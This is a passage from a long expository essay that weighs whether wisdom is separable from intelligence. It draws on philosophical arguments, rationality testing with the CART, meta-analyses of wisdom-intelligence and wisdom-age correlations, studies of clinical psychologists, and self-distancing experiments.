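Fileva and Tresan illustrate the problem with a story about the psychiatrist Leslie Farber, who hosted a discussion group. An esteemed professor was giving the group a lifeless talk about obligation and the good. Farber listened for about 20 minutes, then interrupted to ask what the professor himself thought. Fileva and Tresan consider this wise but doubt that Farber had a justified belief about exactly how long to wait. They compare wisdom to musical ability, which is not a set of beliefs about which sounds to make in what order.

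The defender can reply that a good sense of when to stop is itself an effective means. An agent whose stopping habits serve its goals is more instrumentally rational than one that dithers, even if it cannot prove that it stopped at the best moment. This is a good defense of premise 1, but it makes premise 3 harder to support if intelligence means g. Someone taking Raven's matrices knows that each puzzle has a solution and does not have to decide whether it deserves the effort, so she could score very well and still spend too long on everyday decisions.

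### Questions that give no feedback

Premise 2 is most plausible where people get clear feedback on their mistakes. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, and sees rain on only 50 of them, learns that her forecasts are too high. Someone who is 70% confident that future people matter less than present ones will never get a comparable count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this worry to the philosopher Matt Stichter: if wisdom is a skill at getting things right morally, people need feedback to develop it, but it is hard to tell whether they are getting things right. Feedback is also hard to get on many other philosophical questions.

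One can answer that agents can also correct their beliefs without observing outcomes. Mathematicians find errors by checking proofs, and a philosopher can look for contradictions among her beliefs or ask a critic to attack her argument. A more intelligent agent should be better at all of this, and it can lower its confidence when arguments don't settle a question. These methods remove some errors, but a set of beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. Fileva and Tresan imagine a man named Smith who reads a seemingly decisive moral argument that contains a very subtle fallacy. The people he has good reason to trust on moral questions accept its conclusion, so he justifiably believes that he should let surgeons kill his own children for their organs if this would save more lives. Smith has not been careless, but few people would call it wise to act on this belief.

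Greater intelligence might help Smith find the fallacy, or it might help him build a better defense of the conclusion. It seems to offer little protection against myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of one's own opinions, at least among the university students whom the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes in Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*

This objection therefore seriously weakens premise 2, but it is also a problem for the separate-capacity view. If we have no way to tell which answers to a moral question are right, training wisdom directly is as hard as relying on intelligence to produce it.

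### Does rationality reduce to intelligence?

Suppose premise 1 is right and wisdom is only rationality about means and beliefs. Wisdom could still be separable from intelligence across individuals if people who score high on intelligence tests were often irrational. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) to measure rationality directly, and presented it in their book *The Rationality Quotient*.

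Some researchers describe people as "cognitive misers", who accept a quick intuitive answer when they should stop and think. In a well-known problem, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five. The arithmetic is easy, so a wrong answer often means the person did not check.

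The full CART has 20 subtests, which cover probabilistic and scientific reasoning, resistance to misleading intuitions, and knowledge that helps or hinders rational thought. It also includes four questionnaires about thinking style, which do not count toward the total score, as Stanovich explains in Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*. A short form uses 11 of the subtests and takes most people less than two hours. Stanovich and his colleagues gave it to 372 people, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book. The CART does not assess a person's goals, so Vera and Mark could get the same score.

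The results for the full test come from many studies, often unpublished. In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, Ritchie (2017) reports that scores correlated at 0.695 with a composite of three verbal tests (analogies, antonyms and a word checklist). The two measures therefore share about 48% of their variance (0.695 squared). Ritchie correctly gives this as nearly 50%, but he also mistakenly writes "over two thirds".

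Ritchie thinks this correlation undermines the book's main claim, that intelligence tests ignore rationality. The correlation is higher than Stanovich suggested in 2009, when he described the relation as only small to medium, according to Makay (2019) in *Book Review*. Ritchie also objects that Stanovich and his colleagues did not test whether the CART predicts anything important in people's lives after accounting for IQ. Without that evidence, they may have given a new name to something psychologists already measure.

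The case for a separate test rests on the half of the variance that the two tests don't share. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* argues that the correlations between intelligence and reasoning tasks leave room for "substantial discrepancies" between the two. Even with a correlation of 0.695, if both scores follow a bell curve, about one in six people who are one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability would score below average on the CART. Ritchie himself accepts that there is "still room for smart people to do stupid things". But some of the discrepancy is measurement error, and he expects that a fuller intelligence test and a correction for error would raise the correlation.

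Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, made such a correction and found a lower figure. They gave 331 people four rationality tests and ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control. The correlation between the factors behind the scores, which in principle excludes measurement error, was 0.54, meaning that the factors shared 29% of their variance. This does not refute Ritchie's prediction, because the four tests cover much less of rationality than the CART does, and not all four reflected a common ability. The CART also tests more learned knowledge, which may make it more similar to a verbal measure of intelligence.

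Burgoyne and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues that bears on the question Ritchie says the book avoids. People who scored worse on a different test of decision-making reported worse outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. One explanation is that intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when asked, while rationality tests also measure whether they tend to do so unprompted. If so, premise 3 fails for some highly intelligent people because they do not use the ability they have.

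## Correlations between intelligence tests and wisdom measures in people

People who do well on intelligence tests do only slightly better than other people on wisdom tests. When Dong and colleagues pooled the results from 17 samples, the average correlation was 0.115, so intelligence accounted for about 1% of the variance in wisdom. The correlation between verbal ability and the CART, a test of rational thinking, is much higher, at 0.695. Wisdom as psychologists measure it therefore seems less closely related to intelligence than good reasoning about means and beliefs is.

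If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.115 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence score will also have the higher wisdom score about 54% of the time. If the scores were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

These correlations are evidence about whether wisdom is separable from intelligence across individuals. They do not show whether people need some intelligence to be wise or whether the two grow together.

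### Pooling the studies

For a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, Dong and colleagues searched a database of psychology articles in 2017 and again in 2021, checked the articles' reference lists, and asked other researchers for unpublished data. Out of several hundred records on wisdom and intelligence, they kept 16 articles and unpublished projects that used one of eight established wisdom tests.

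Those projects supplied 56 correlations, because many participants took more than one test. Someone who takes two wisdom tests and four intelligence tests contributes to eight correlations, and these are not independent. Dong and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, and estimated that chance accounted for 23% of the variation in the correlations, differences within studies for 50%, and differences between studies for 27%. The choice of test thus seems to matter more than the choice of participants.

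| Correlations included | Average r | 95% confidence interval | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.115 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 1.3% |
| Performance measures of wisdom | 0.148 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 2.2% |
| Self-report measures of wisdom | 0.034 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 0.1% |
| Berlin interview | 0.224 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 5.0% |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning (performance) | 0.046 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.2% |
| Crystallized intelligence | 0.213 | 0.15 to 0.28 | 4.5% |
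| Fluid intelligence | 0.065 | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.4% |
| Mixed tests of general intelligence | 0.031 | −0.07 to 0.13 | 0.1% |

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, as it does for self-report measures, the data are consistent with no relation.

Selective publication of striking results does not seem to have exaggerated the correlation in this meta-analysis. About 41% of the correlations came from unpublished work, and these averaged 0.115, the same as the published ones. But most research on wisdom comes from Western, educated and rich countries, so the averages may not hold elsewhere.

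### Why the choice of test matters

The Berlin interview has the strongest relation to intelligence, with a correlation of 0.224, which is medium-sized by the conventions of personality psychology that Dong and colleagues follow. One would expect this, because the Berlin definition treats wisdom as expert knowledge about life. Grossmann's measure, which scores how people reason about a conflict rather than what they know, has almost no relation to intelligence. The same is true of the questionnaire on which people rate their own wise reasoning in a recent conflict. Its average correlation was −0.10, with a wide interval that includes zero.

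Dong and colleagues also predicted that intelligence would correlate more strongly with performance measures of wisdom than with self-report measures. A person who has to solve a dilemma in front of an interviewer probably tries hard, so the test measures the best she can do, as an intelligence test does. On a self-report questionnaire, she describes how she usually thinks and feels. If she can reason wisely but seldom does, only the performance measure would reflect her intelligence.

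Another weakness of questionnaires is that people can give answers that make them look good. Scores on Ardelt's three-dimensional wisdom scale correlate at 0.27 with this tendency, but at only 0.08 with intelligence. A weak correlation between IQ and self-reported wisdom is therefore poor evidence that wisdom and intelligence are separate, and the results for performance measures deserve more weight.

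The gap between wisdom's correlations with crystallized and fluid intelligence is harder to interpret. It fits the idea that wisdom draws more on accumulated knowledge than on skill with new puzzles. However, Dong and colleagues tested each explanation for the differences one at a time, so their averages do not distinguish the effect of the type of intelligence from the effect of the wisdom measure. If the studies with vocabulary tests also used the Berlin interview more often, part of the gap would be due to the interview.

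The result for mixed tests is odd for the same reason. A test that combines fluid and crystallized items should come closest to g, and its correlation with wisdom should lie between 0.065 and 0.213, but it was only 0.031. Perhaps the studies with mixed tests used wisdom measures that have little relation to any kind of intelligence.

*The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning* (Darboh, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, found a similar pattern in a second meta-analysis, which combined 22 studies and sorted their cognitive tests into six groups. Wisdom was positively related to crystallized and fluid intelligence, and the evidence was most robust for crystallized intelligence. The average effects for general intellectual functioning, memory, attention and executive function (the control of one's own attention and actions) did not differ reliably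 from zero.

Both meta-analyses found a link between wisdom and crystallized intelligence and none with general measures of intelligence, but they grouped the tests differently. Dong and colleagues counted Raven's matrices as fluid intelligence, along with tests of processing speed, digit span (repeating strings of numbers) and trail making (connecting numbered or lettered circles in order). Darboh had separate groups for memory, attention and executive function, where some of these tests would fit more naturally. If such tests are unrelated to wisdom, including them would have lowered Dong and colleagues' average correlation for fluid intelligence.

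Darboh also tested 344 healthy adults. Memory predicted their scores on the Berlin interview better than their scores on two wisdom questionnaires, which again shows a difference between performance and self-report measures. Some of the memory tests covered semantic memory, or knowledge of facts and word meanings, which overlaps with crystallized intelligence. This may explain why the result differs from the null result for memory in the meta-analysis.

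### How much of wisdom is left after 33 other scales

An average correlation with single tests could understate the role of intelligence, because several tests together might predict wisdom better than any one of them. *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance* (Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes, 1997) examined this in 125 adults from the Berlin area, aged 19 to 87, including farmers, students, civil servants and unemployed people.

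Each participant talked through three dilemmas: a friend who calls to say he has decided to commit suicide, the discovery that one has not achieved what one planned in life, and a 14-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. Ten raters read all 375 transcripts, each scoring one Berlin criterion. Participants also completed 12 tests with 33 scales. Four scales measured intelligence, 12 measured personality, and 17 covered what Staudinger and colleagues call the interface between the two, such as creativity, social intelligence and thinking styles.

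Vocabulary correlated with wisdom at 0.34, Raven's matrices at 0.29 and practical knowledge at 0.24. Openness to experience, a personality trait, correlated more strongly, at 0.42. The four intelligence tests together explained 16% of the variance in wisdom, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.40. That is much higher than the meta-analytic average, partly because it combines four tests.

Staudinger and colleagues then tested how much of the variance in wisdom scores only intelligence could explain. The ten scales that predicted wisdom best explained 40% of the variance together. Without the two intelligence tests, the other eight explained 38%, so intelligence uniquely explained 2%. Personality also uniquely explained 2%, and the interface measures uniquely explained 15%. The remaining 21% was shared by two or three of these groups.

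The two intelligence tests alone explained 15% of the variation in wisdom scores, but 13 of those percentage points overlapped with the other scales, which left 2%. One of the overlapping scales measured creativity by asking participants to list words with a given ending or think up titles for a story. If intelligence makes people better at such tasks, and creative thinking makes them wiser, then removing everything creativity explains also removes part of the effect of intelligence. The contribution of intelligence in this sample therefore lies between 2% and about 16%.

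All 33 scales together left about half of the variance in wisdom unexplained. The true unexplained share is probably higher, because with 125 people, 33 scales of random numbers would explain about 27% of the variance by chance (33/124). The standard adjustment for this lowers the explained share from about half to roughly a third.

Some of the unexplained variation could be random error in the wisdom scores. To check, Staudinger and colleagues tested whether a person's scores on two of the dilemmas helped predict their score on the third, after accounting for all 33 scales. The other two scores explained a further 7% of the variation for the suicide dilemma, 24% for the one about unmet goals and 25% for the family dilemma. Random error in one score would not predict another, so the interview must measure something consistent that the 33 scales miss.

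It is less certain that this something is wisdom. The same raters read all three of a person's answers, so liking or disliking her way of talking may have affected every score. A habit of giving long, qualified answers would also carry over from one dilemma to the next. Still, the raters' criteria correspond to what other people mean by wisdom. In earlier research that Staudinger and colleagues cite, scores on the five criteria correlated at 0.79 with how wise ordinary readers found the same transcripts.

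### Correcting for random error

Every test score contains some random error. A participant may be tired, misread a question or get a strict rater. Such errors make two traits look less related than they are, because the random error in one score is unrelated to the random error in the other.

A test's reliability is the proportion of the variance in its scores that is not random error. If researchers know the reliability of both tests, they can estimate what the correlation would be without error:

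corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Dong and colleagues averaged the reported correlations without correcting for measurement error, so their figures are probably too low. As an illustration, suppose that the Berlin interview has a reliability of 0.70 and the intelligence tests 0.85. The corrected correlation is then 0.224/√(0.70 × 0.85), or about 0.29, and the shared variance rises from 5% to about 8%.

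Other assumptions about reliability do not change the corrected correlation much. In the sample of 125 adults, the wisdom scores were consistent enough across criteria and dilemmas to suggest a reliability of 0.93, which gives a corrected correlation of only 0.25. With very pessimistic reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.70, it is 0.38, or 14% of the variance. For the corrected correlation to reach 0.80, the interview's reliability would have to be about 0.09, which is almost pure noise, so random error alone cannot be hiding a close relation between Berlin wisdom and intelligence.

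### Do wisdom tests measure the same thing?

A more serious worry is that the tests may be consistent and still fail to measure wisdom. Dong and colleagues report that correlations between different wisdom tests usually fall between 0.20 and 0.40, citing the 2013 study by Glück and colleagues as an example. Because the tests agree so poorly, a critic can argue that a weak link between IQ and wisdom scores shows only that the wisdom scores are bad.

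Individual cognitive tests, such as those of reasoning, vocabulary and memory, also correlate at only about 0.30 on average, yet psychologists can identify a general factor, g, by combining many of them. The comparison with wisdom tests is imperfect, because vocabulary and memory tests are supposed to measure different abilities, while every wisdom test is supposed to measure wisdom. But it suggests a way to estimate how strongly wisdom and intelligence would correlate if researchers had a good measure of each.

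If all wisdom tests are imperfect measures of one underlying trait, and all intelligence tests are imperfect measures of g, the formula for correcting a correlation still works with the average correlation among tests of each kind in place of the reliabilities. If both averages are 0.30, the correlation between wisdom and g would be 0.115/√(0.30 × 0.30), or 0.38. It would rise to 0.47 if the average for wisdom tests were 0.20, and fall to 0.33 if it were 0.40. Wisdom and g would then share between 11% and 22% of their variance.

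This calculation is rough, but it is a better answer to the critic than the raw correlations are. The relation could well be moderate instead of weak. Even then, it would be lower than the 0.54 correlation that Burgoyne and colleagues found between the common factors behind tests of rationality and tests of cognitive ability, and much too low to treat wisdom and intelligence as the same trait.

The calculation also assumes that all the tests measure a single kind of wisdom, and the data do not fit that assumption well. If it were true, tests would differ in their correlation with intelligence only because some measure wisdom better than others. The average correlation was 0.224 for the Berlin interview but −0.013 for a questionnaire about self-transcendence, which asks about inner peace and a sense of connection with the world. If there is only one kind of wisdom, either the questionnaire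 barely measures it or the interview also measures something that depends on intelligence, such as general knowledge. Alternatively, the tests may measure different things that are all called wisdom, each with its own relation to intelligence.

It therefore helps to check whether a wisdom test correlates with the traits it should. The Berlin interview passes this check reasonably well. In the meta-analysis, its scores correlated at 0.21 with openness to experience and 0.22 with personal growth and a sense of purpose, so its correlation with intelligence is weak even though it picks up other qualities people associate with wisdom.

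Grossmann's measure does less well. Apart from a small correlation with age, it had no reliable relation to any trait or outcome in the meta-analysis. Its correlation was 0.035 with openness and 0.119 with life satisfaction (interval −0.12 to 0.36). Participants answer fairly consistently from one conflict to the next, so the scores are not just noise. But the near-zero correlation with IQ is weaker evidence for a separate capacity than it looks, because the measure is also unrelated to almost everything else.

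### Narrow samples and articulate speakers

Correlations also shrink when the people in a study are too similar. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a study of university students leaves out most people with low intelligence scores. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population. If it were 10 in the samples behind the Berlin average, the usual correction for this narrower range would raise the correlation from 0.224 to about 0.33.

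Staudinger and colleagues reply that their sample was too diverse for this to explain their results. Its members had 8 to 16 years of schooling, and 8 was the legal minimum in Germany. The correlations of 0.34 with vocabulary and 0.29 with Raven's matrices were somewhat higher than the Berlin average in the meta-analysis, as expected if other samples were less diverse. But with only 125 people, the correlation with vocabulary could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.49, so the difference may be due to chance.

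The correlation could also be too high, because raters read transcripts and may mistake eloquence for wisdom. One of the top answers to the suicide dilemma begins by distinguishing the problem's pragmatic side from its philosophical side. A less educated speaker might give equally good advice without using such terms, and get a lower score. Part of the link between Berlin wisdom scores and vocabulary would then reflect the raters' preference for educated language.

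Staudinger and colleagues point out that in their earlier studies the groups they expected to be wiser still scored higher after they controlled for verbal ability. This shows that the interview measures more than eloquence, but eloquence could still inflate the correlation with IQ. Grossmann's measure is better evidence against this concern. It also relies on raters who judge what people say about a dilemma, but its scores have almost no relation to intelligence, so rating people's words does not by itself produce a correlation with IQ. Eloquence may still inflate the correlation for the Berlin criteria, which give more credit for the breadth of an answer.

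Narrow samples may make the correlation between intelligence and wisdom look weaker than it is, while articulate speakers may make it look stronger. Neither correction is large enough to make the Berlin correlation strong.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Wisdom may require intelligence even if the two are only weakly correlated. Staudinger and colleagues read the research on how ordinary people think about wisdom as consistent with the view that intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. Psychologists sometimes call this the triangular hypothesis, after the shape it would produce on a graph. The graph would have a dot for each person, with intelligence increasing from left to right and wisdom from bottom to top. The dots on the left would all lie near the bottom, because nobody with very low intelligence could be very wise. The dots on the right would range from bottom to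 top, because a highly intelligent person could be either wise or foolish.

There are two versions of the hypothesis, and they predict very different correlations. In the first, intelligence limits wisdom only at the low end. Suppose both are scored from 0 to 100 and people are spread evenly across the range of intelligence. Above an intelligence of about 17, a person's wisdom is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Below 17, the highest possible wisdom falls in proportion to intelligence, so someone at 8.5 can reach only 50. The correlation across the whole population would be about 0.22, almost exactly the Berlin average. But intelligence makes no difference to the wisdom of the five sixths of people above 17, so the correlation would be zero in a study that left out the lowest sixth.

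In the second version, a person's wisdom can be anything from 0 up to her own intelligence score, so the limit keeps rising even among bright people. The correlation would then be about 0.65. Random error of the size assumed earlier would lower it to 0.50, still more than twice the Berlin average.

The observed correlations therefore fit a low threshold better than a limit that rises steadily across the whole range. But narrow samples make the two harder to tell apart. If a study included only people from the upper half of the range, a steadily rising limit would produce a correlation of 0.31, which random error would reduce to about 0.24. A correlation of 0.22 in a sample of well-educated volunteers is compatible with both.

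The two versions have different implications for the by-product view. If the threshold is low, most adults already have enough intelligence for wisdom, and more would not help them. If intelligence sets a rising limit on how wise people can become, more of it would raise that limit but would not guarantee wisdom.

To find out whether wisdom requires some level of intelligence, researchers have to measure the correlation and also check whether people with low intelligence scores ever score high on wisdom. They can plot the two scores against each other, draw a line above the highest dots, and measure how much of the graph lies empty above it and whether the line levels off. This requires many participants of well below average intelligence. If the wisdom test asks people to explain their thinking aloud, someone who struggles to put thoughts into words will score low even if he would handle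 the situation well. A lack of high wisdom scores in this group could then reflect difficulty talking about a dilemma rather than a lack of wisdom in handling one.

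## How wisdom and intelligence change with age and experience

Fluid intelligence declines through adulthood. If wisdom holds steady or rises over the same years, the two cannot be the same capacity. This argument bears on whether wisdom and intelligence can develop separately, although it concerns the decline of fluid intelligence rather than its growth.

The argument is valid but proves less than it may seem to, because crystallized intelligence also holds up well with age. So would wisdom if it were only learned knowledge about life. A flat trend with age can therefore distinguish wisdom from skill at solving new puzzles, but not from accumulated knowledge.

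It also cannot show that people become wise without fluid intelligence. Dong and colleagues describe a theory in which fluid intelligence lets people think in complex ways about their experience, and crystallized intelligence is closer to the knowledge that results. A woman might need quick reasoning at 35 to work out why her marriage failed, and still have the lesson at 70, when she reasons more slowly.

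General intelligence has no single age trend to compare with that of wisdom. Scores would decline steeply with age on a test made up mostly of abstract puzzles, but hardly at all on one made up mostly of vocabulary questions. Comparing wisdom with each kind of intelligence separately is more informative.

### Conflicts in Michigan and Tokyo

The best-known evidence that wisdom grows with age comes from *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (Grossmann, Na and colleagues, 2010), which used Grossmann's measure of wise reasoning. A representative community sample of Americans read stories about social conflicts, and those aged 60 and older saw more points of view, looked harder for compromise and more readily admitted what they did not know. Richard Nisbett, the study's senior author, told HealthDay (2010) that there was now "some evidence" for the old belief that age brings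 wisdom.

*Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa, Izumi and colleagues, 2012) then compared 225 people from Washtenaw County, Michigan, with 186 from Tokyo. The participants, aged 25 to 75, took Grossmann's performance measure in two sessions. One covered conflicts between groups, such as a dispute on a poor Pacific island over whether to let foreign oil companies in, and the other covered conflicts between siblings, friends or spouses. The coders could not see the participants' ages.

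The same people took intelligence tests, so their age trends can be compared directly:

| Measure | Correlation with age, United States | Correlation with age, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Dot matching (processing speed) | −0.45 | −0.53 |
| Pattern matching (processing speed) | −0.42 | −0.61 |
| Digit span | −0.18 | −0.37 |
| Vocabulary and comprehension | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Wise reasoning about groups | 0.53 | −0.01 |
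| Wise reasoning about personal conflicts | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Older participants talked more, and longer answers tended to score higher, so Grossmann and colleagues removed the effect of length before computing the wise reasoning correlations.

The American results separate wise reasoning from both fluid and crystallized intelligence. Wise reasoning rose with age, while fluid scores fell and crystallized scores hardly changed. After Grossmann and colleagues controlled for education, occupation and crystallized intelligence, age still correlated with wise reasoning at 0.50 for group conflicts and 0.25 for personal ones.

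Two abilities can follow different paths with age and still go together among people of the same age. If everyone lost ten points of fluid intelligence between 30 and 70 but nobody changed rank, the sharpest 30-year-olds could still be the wisest 70-year-olds. The American data allow a rough check. Processing speed correlated with wise reasoning about groups at −0.21, as if slowness made people wise, but older people were both slower and wiser. A partial correlation removes the effect of age. If speed correlates with age at −0.45, as dot matching does, the partial correlation is

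(−0.21 − 0.53 × (−0.45)) / √((1 − 0.53²)(1 − 0.45²)) ≈ 0.04

The same calculation gives about 0.12 for personal conflicts. So among Americans of the same age, fast thinkers reasoned about conflicts only slightly more wisely than slow ones, if at all.

In Tokyo, wise reasoning neither rose nor fell with age, although fluid scores dropped at least as steeply as in Michigan, so the argument from aging applies there too. Younger Japanese reasoned more wisely than younger Americans about both group and personal conflicts, even though the two groups had similar fluid scores. Among older adults, the Americans did better on group conflicts, while the Japanese kept a smaller lead on personal ones.

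Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese upbringing encourages harmony, so people learn early how to prevent conflicts. Americans have more conflicts and may go on learning from them for decades. If this is right, wise reasoning depends on what people have had the chance to learn, and age matters only because it brings more chances. But Grossmann and colleagues relied on earlier research for how often people in each country have conflicts, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

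Older Americans were barely more likely than younger ones to recognize the limits of their knowledge, which experts rate among the most important marks of wisdom. This weakens the claim that they were wiser in general. In reasoning about groups, this recognition correlated with age at only 0.12, compared with 0.37 for taking other perspectives and 0.34 for looking for compromise. In reasoning about personal conflicts, its correlation with age was 0.04.

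### A much smaller trend across many studies

The Michigan result for group conflicts is unusually high. Dong and colleagues pooled 139 correlations between age and wisdom from 98 samples and found an average of 0.042. If age and wisdom both follow a bell curve, the older of two people picked at random would be wiser about 51% of the time. With the Michigan correlation of 0.53, the figure would be 68%.

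Grossmann's performance measure had an average correlation with age of 0.109. Three self-report questionnaires also had small positive correlations, between 0.05 and 0.10. The Berlin interview had a correlation of −0.024, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.05, so the data are consistent with no change.

The type of problem may explain part of the difference. According to Rakoczy (2017), age differences in perspective-taking depend on the task's instructions and on how relevant and familiar the task is to people of a given age. On tasks that favor no age group, perspective-taking seems to stay stable through most of adulthood. Increases with age appear when researchers present real conflicts and ask concrete questions about what the people involved might do, as Grossmann does. But a review of economic and social decision making, also called *Aging and wisdom*, cites a later American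 study that found no age difference in wise reasoning about personal conflicts.

An average correlation near zero could also result from a rise followed by a fall, because a correlation measures only a straight-line trend. Some studies that Dong and colleagues cite found that wisdom peaked in middle age, but another found that it was lowest then. In samples of older people, mostly over 60, the average correlation between age and wisdom was −0.113. Its confidence interval runs from −0.225 to almost exactly zero, so the evidence for a decline is weak. But these samples cover a narrower range of ages than samples of all adults, so a correlation of this size would mean a faster change per year.

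A late decline would fit the idea that wisdom requires a minimum level of intelligence. Fluid intelligence could fall for decades without affecting a person's judgment, until it dropped below that level. Dong and colleagues mention that a decline could come from weaker problem-solving as fluid intelligence falls, or from less openness to new ideas. Only the first cause would link wisdom to intelligence, and the correlation between wisdom and age is not enough to distinguish them.

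Darboh tested 181 younger and 163 older adults. The two groups did about equally well on the Berlin interview, but the older adults rated themselves higher on the two questionnaires. One includes a question about whether people have overcome many painful events in their lives. A 70-year-old has had more time to do so than a 25-year-old, regardless of what she learned, so the interview result is better evidence about judgment.

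Memory predicted Berlin scores more strongly among older adults than among younger ones. This fits the idea that people draw more on what they know as their fluid intelligence declines. If so, crystallized intelligence keeps Berlin wisdom stable with age, and the two may not be separable.

Darboh's meta-analysis of 52 studies found a positive effect of age, which was larger for general wisdom (insight into life as a whole) than for personal wisdom (insight into oneself). Her comparison of younger and older adults found the reverse pattern between the Berlin interview, which measures general wisdom, and the questionnaires, which measure personal wisdom. Dong and colleagues found almost no difference between performance and self-report measures, whose average correlations with age were 0.047 and 0.040. The meta-analyses therefore do not establish which kind of wisdom grows more with age, but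 in Dong and colleagues' data any growth is slight.

### Experience apart from age

People of the same age can have very different experience. A 60-year-old family therapist has spent decades thinking about other people's marriages, grief and quarrels, while a 60-year-old engineer may have spent them thinking about bridges. If experience with such personal problems makes people wiser, the therapist should do better on a wisdom test than an equally intelligent engineer.

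*What predicts wisdom-related performance?* studied 36 clinical psychologists and 54 highly educated people in other professions, all women aged 25 to 82. They talked through two problems about planning a life and took tests of intelligence and personality. Training and practice in clinical psychology predicted their wisdom scores better than any other factor. Intelligence and personality together explained 14% of the variance, and personality mattered more. The most important traits were openness to experience and being neither very introverted nor very extraverted.

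Intelligence probably played a small role partly because highly educated women have a narrow range of ability. In the more varied Berlin sample, intelligence tests alone explained slightly more than 14% of the variance. But the narrow range of ability does not explain why the psychologists did better than women in other professions.

A smaller study, *Occupational settings facilitating wisdom-related knowledge*, compared 24 female clinicians with 36 other professional women and found the same advantage on all five Berlin criteria. This result makes it less likely that the psychologists merely knew more facts about human development, since the criteria also include value relativism and managing uncertainty.

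The comparison still cannot prove that clinical practice makes people wiser, because women who were already thoughtful about other people's lives may have been more likely to become psychologists. Some of the predictive power of training overlapped with that of personality. This would be expected if personality influenced the choice of career, but years of clinical work might also change personality.

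The interview also resembles a psychologist's job, which involves listening to a stranger's problem, considering the background and avoiding hasty conclusions. A psychologist may do this better in an interview than in a quarrel with her own son, and a psychotherapist whose private life is in disarray would have the same advantage. Psychologists also wrote the scoring criteria, so the criteria may reward the way psychologists talk.

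People whom outsiders nominated as wise did as well as clinical psychologists on Berlin tasks, so a high score doesn't require clinical training. *People nominated as wise* reports that they did especially well on a problem about existential life management and on value relativism. The same study found that older adults did as well as younger ones up to the age of 80.

Together with the flat age trend for the Berlin interview, these results suggest that forty more years of ordinary life make little or no difference to the average score. People whose work consists of thinking about other people's lives score clearly higher. A simple version of the by-product view does not easily explain why highly educated women in other professions scored lower than they did. These studies do not rule out a more careful version, in which intelligence produces wisdom when people apply it to the right problems.

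### Different generations and the people who stay away

Dong and colleagues point out that every study in their meta-analysis of age was cross-sectional, meaning that it compared people of different ages at one time. The 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds in such a study also grew up in different decades, so differences between cohorts (groups of people born around the same time) can look like effects of aging.

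For example, 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds could get the same score on a wisdom test today even if wisdom changes with age. Suppose both groups score 50, but better schooling has raised the score people get at age 30 by 2 points for every 20 years between births. The 70-year-olds were born 40 years earlier, so they would have scored 46 at age 30 and gained 4 points since. If earlier generations had instead scored higher at age 30, equal scores today would mean that the 70-year-olds had lost points.

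Cohort differences might explain the contrast between Michigan and Tokyo. The oldest Japanese participants were children during or soon after the Second World War, and their upbringing differed greatly from that of younger people in the same city. Grossmann and colleagues controlled for education but could not control for everything else that had changed.

Selection bias is a second problem. Only 54% of the eligible people in Michigan and 53% in Tokyo agreed to take part in two two-hour sessions. A forgetful or frail 74-year-old is probably less likely to volunteer than a healthy one. The older participants in such studies may therefore be sharper and wiser than most people their age, so researchers could miss a late decline in wisdom.

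A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so differences between generations are not mistaken for effects of aging. Its results can still be skewed, because people who are doing badly tend to drop out, those who remain get practice at the test, and an event such as a war or a recession can change everyone's answers between sessions. Dong and colleagues wrote that no longitudinal study had yet examined how wisdom changes with age.

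Such a study could also compare changes within individuals. In a cross-sectional study, average wisdom may stay flat across ages because nobody changes, or because some people gain as much as others lose. If the people whose fluid intelligence fell most also lost the most wisdom, the flat average would mask a dependence on intelligence. If they stayed as wise as before, that would suggest that wisdom can outlast the fluid intelligence that may have helped produce it. This would be much better evidence than any comparison of different people of different ages.

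## Experiments that change wise reasoning in the same person

Experiments can test whether wisdom is separable from general intelligence by giving people a brief instruction and measuring whether they reason more wisely. If an instruction that takes a minute works, general intelligence cannot be what changed, because it does not rise that quickly. These experiments are also less vulnerable to poor wisdom tests than correlational studies are. Random error in a test can make two closely related traits look unrelated, but in an experiment it only makes a real effect harder to detect.

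Most of these experiments compare groups of people rather than measuring the same person twice. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so that the groups have roughly the same average intelligence, and give each group a different instruction. If one group reasons more wisely, its members are presumably reasoning better than they would have with the other instruction.

### Self-distancing

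Self-distancing means thinking about one's own situation as an outside observer would. Kross and Grossmann (2012), in *Boosting wisdom*, tested it with 57 University of Michigan seniors and recent graduates who had not found a job during the recession. Each told an interviewer how the economy would affect their career. About half imagined the events unfolding before their own eyes, and the rest imagined them as a distant observer would.

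Raters scored the transcripts without knowing which instruction each student had received. The distanced students were more likely to acknowledge the limits of their knowledge and to expect circumstances to change. The instruction accounted for 11% of the variance in scores for acknowledging limits and 12% in scores for expecting change.

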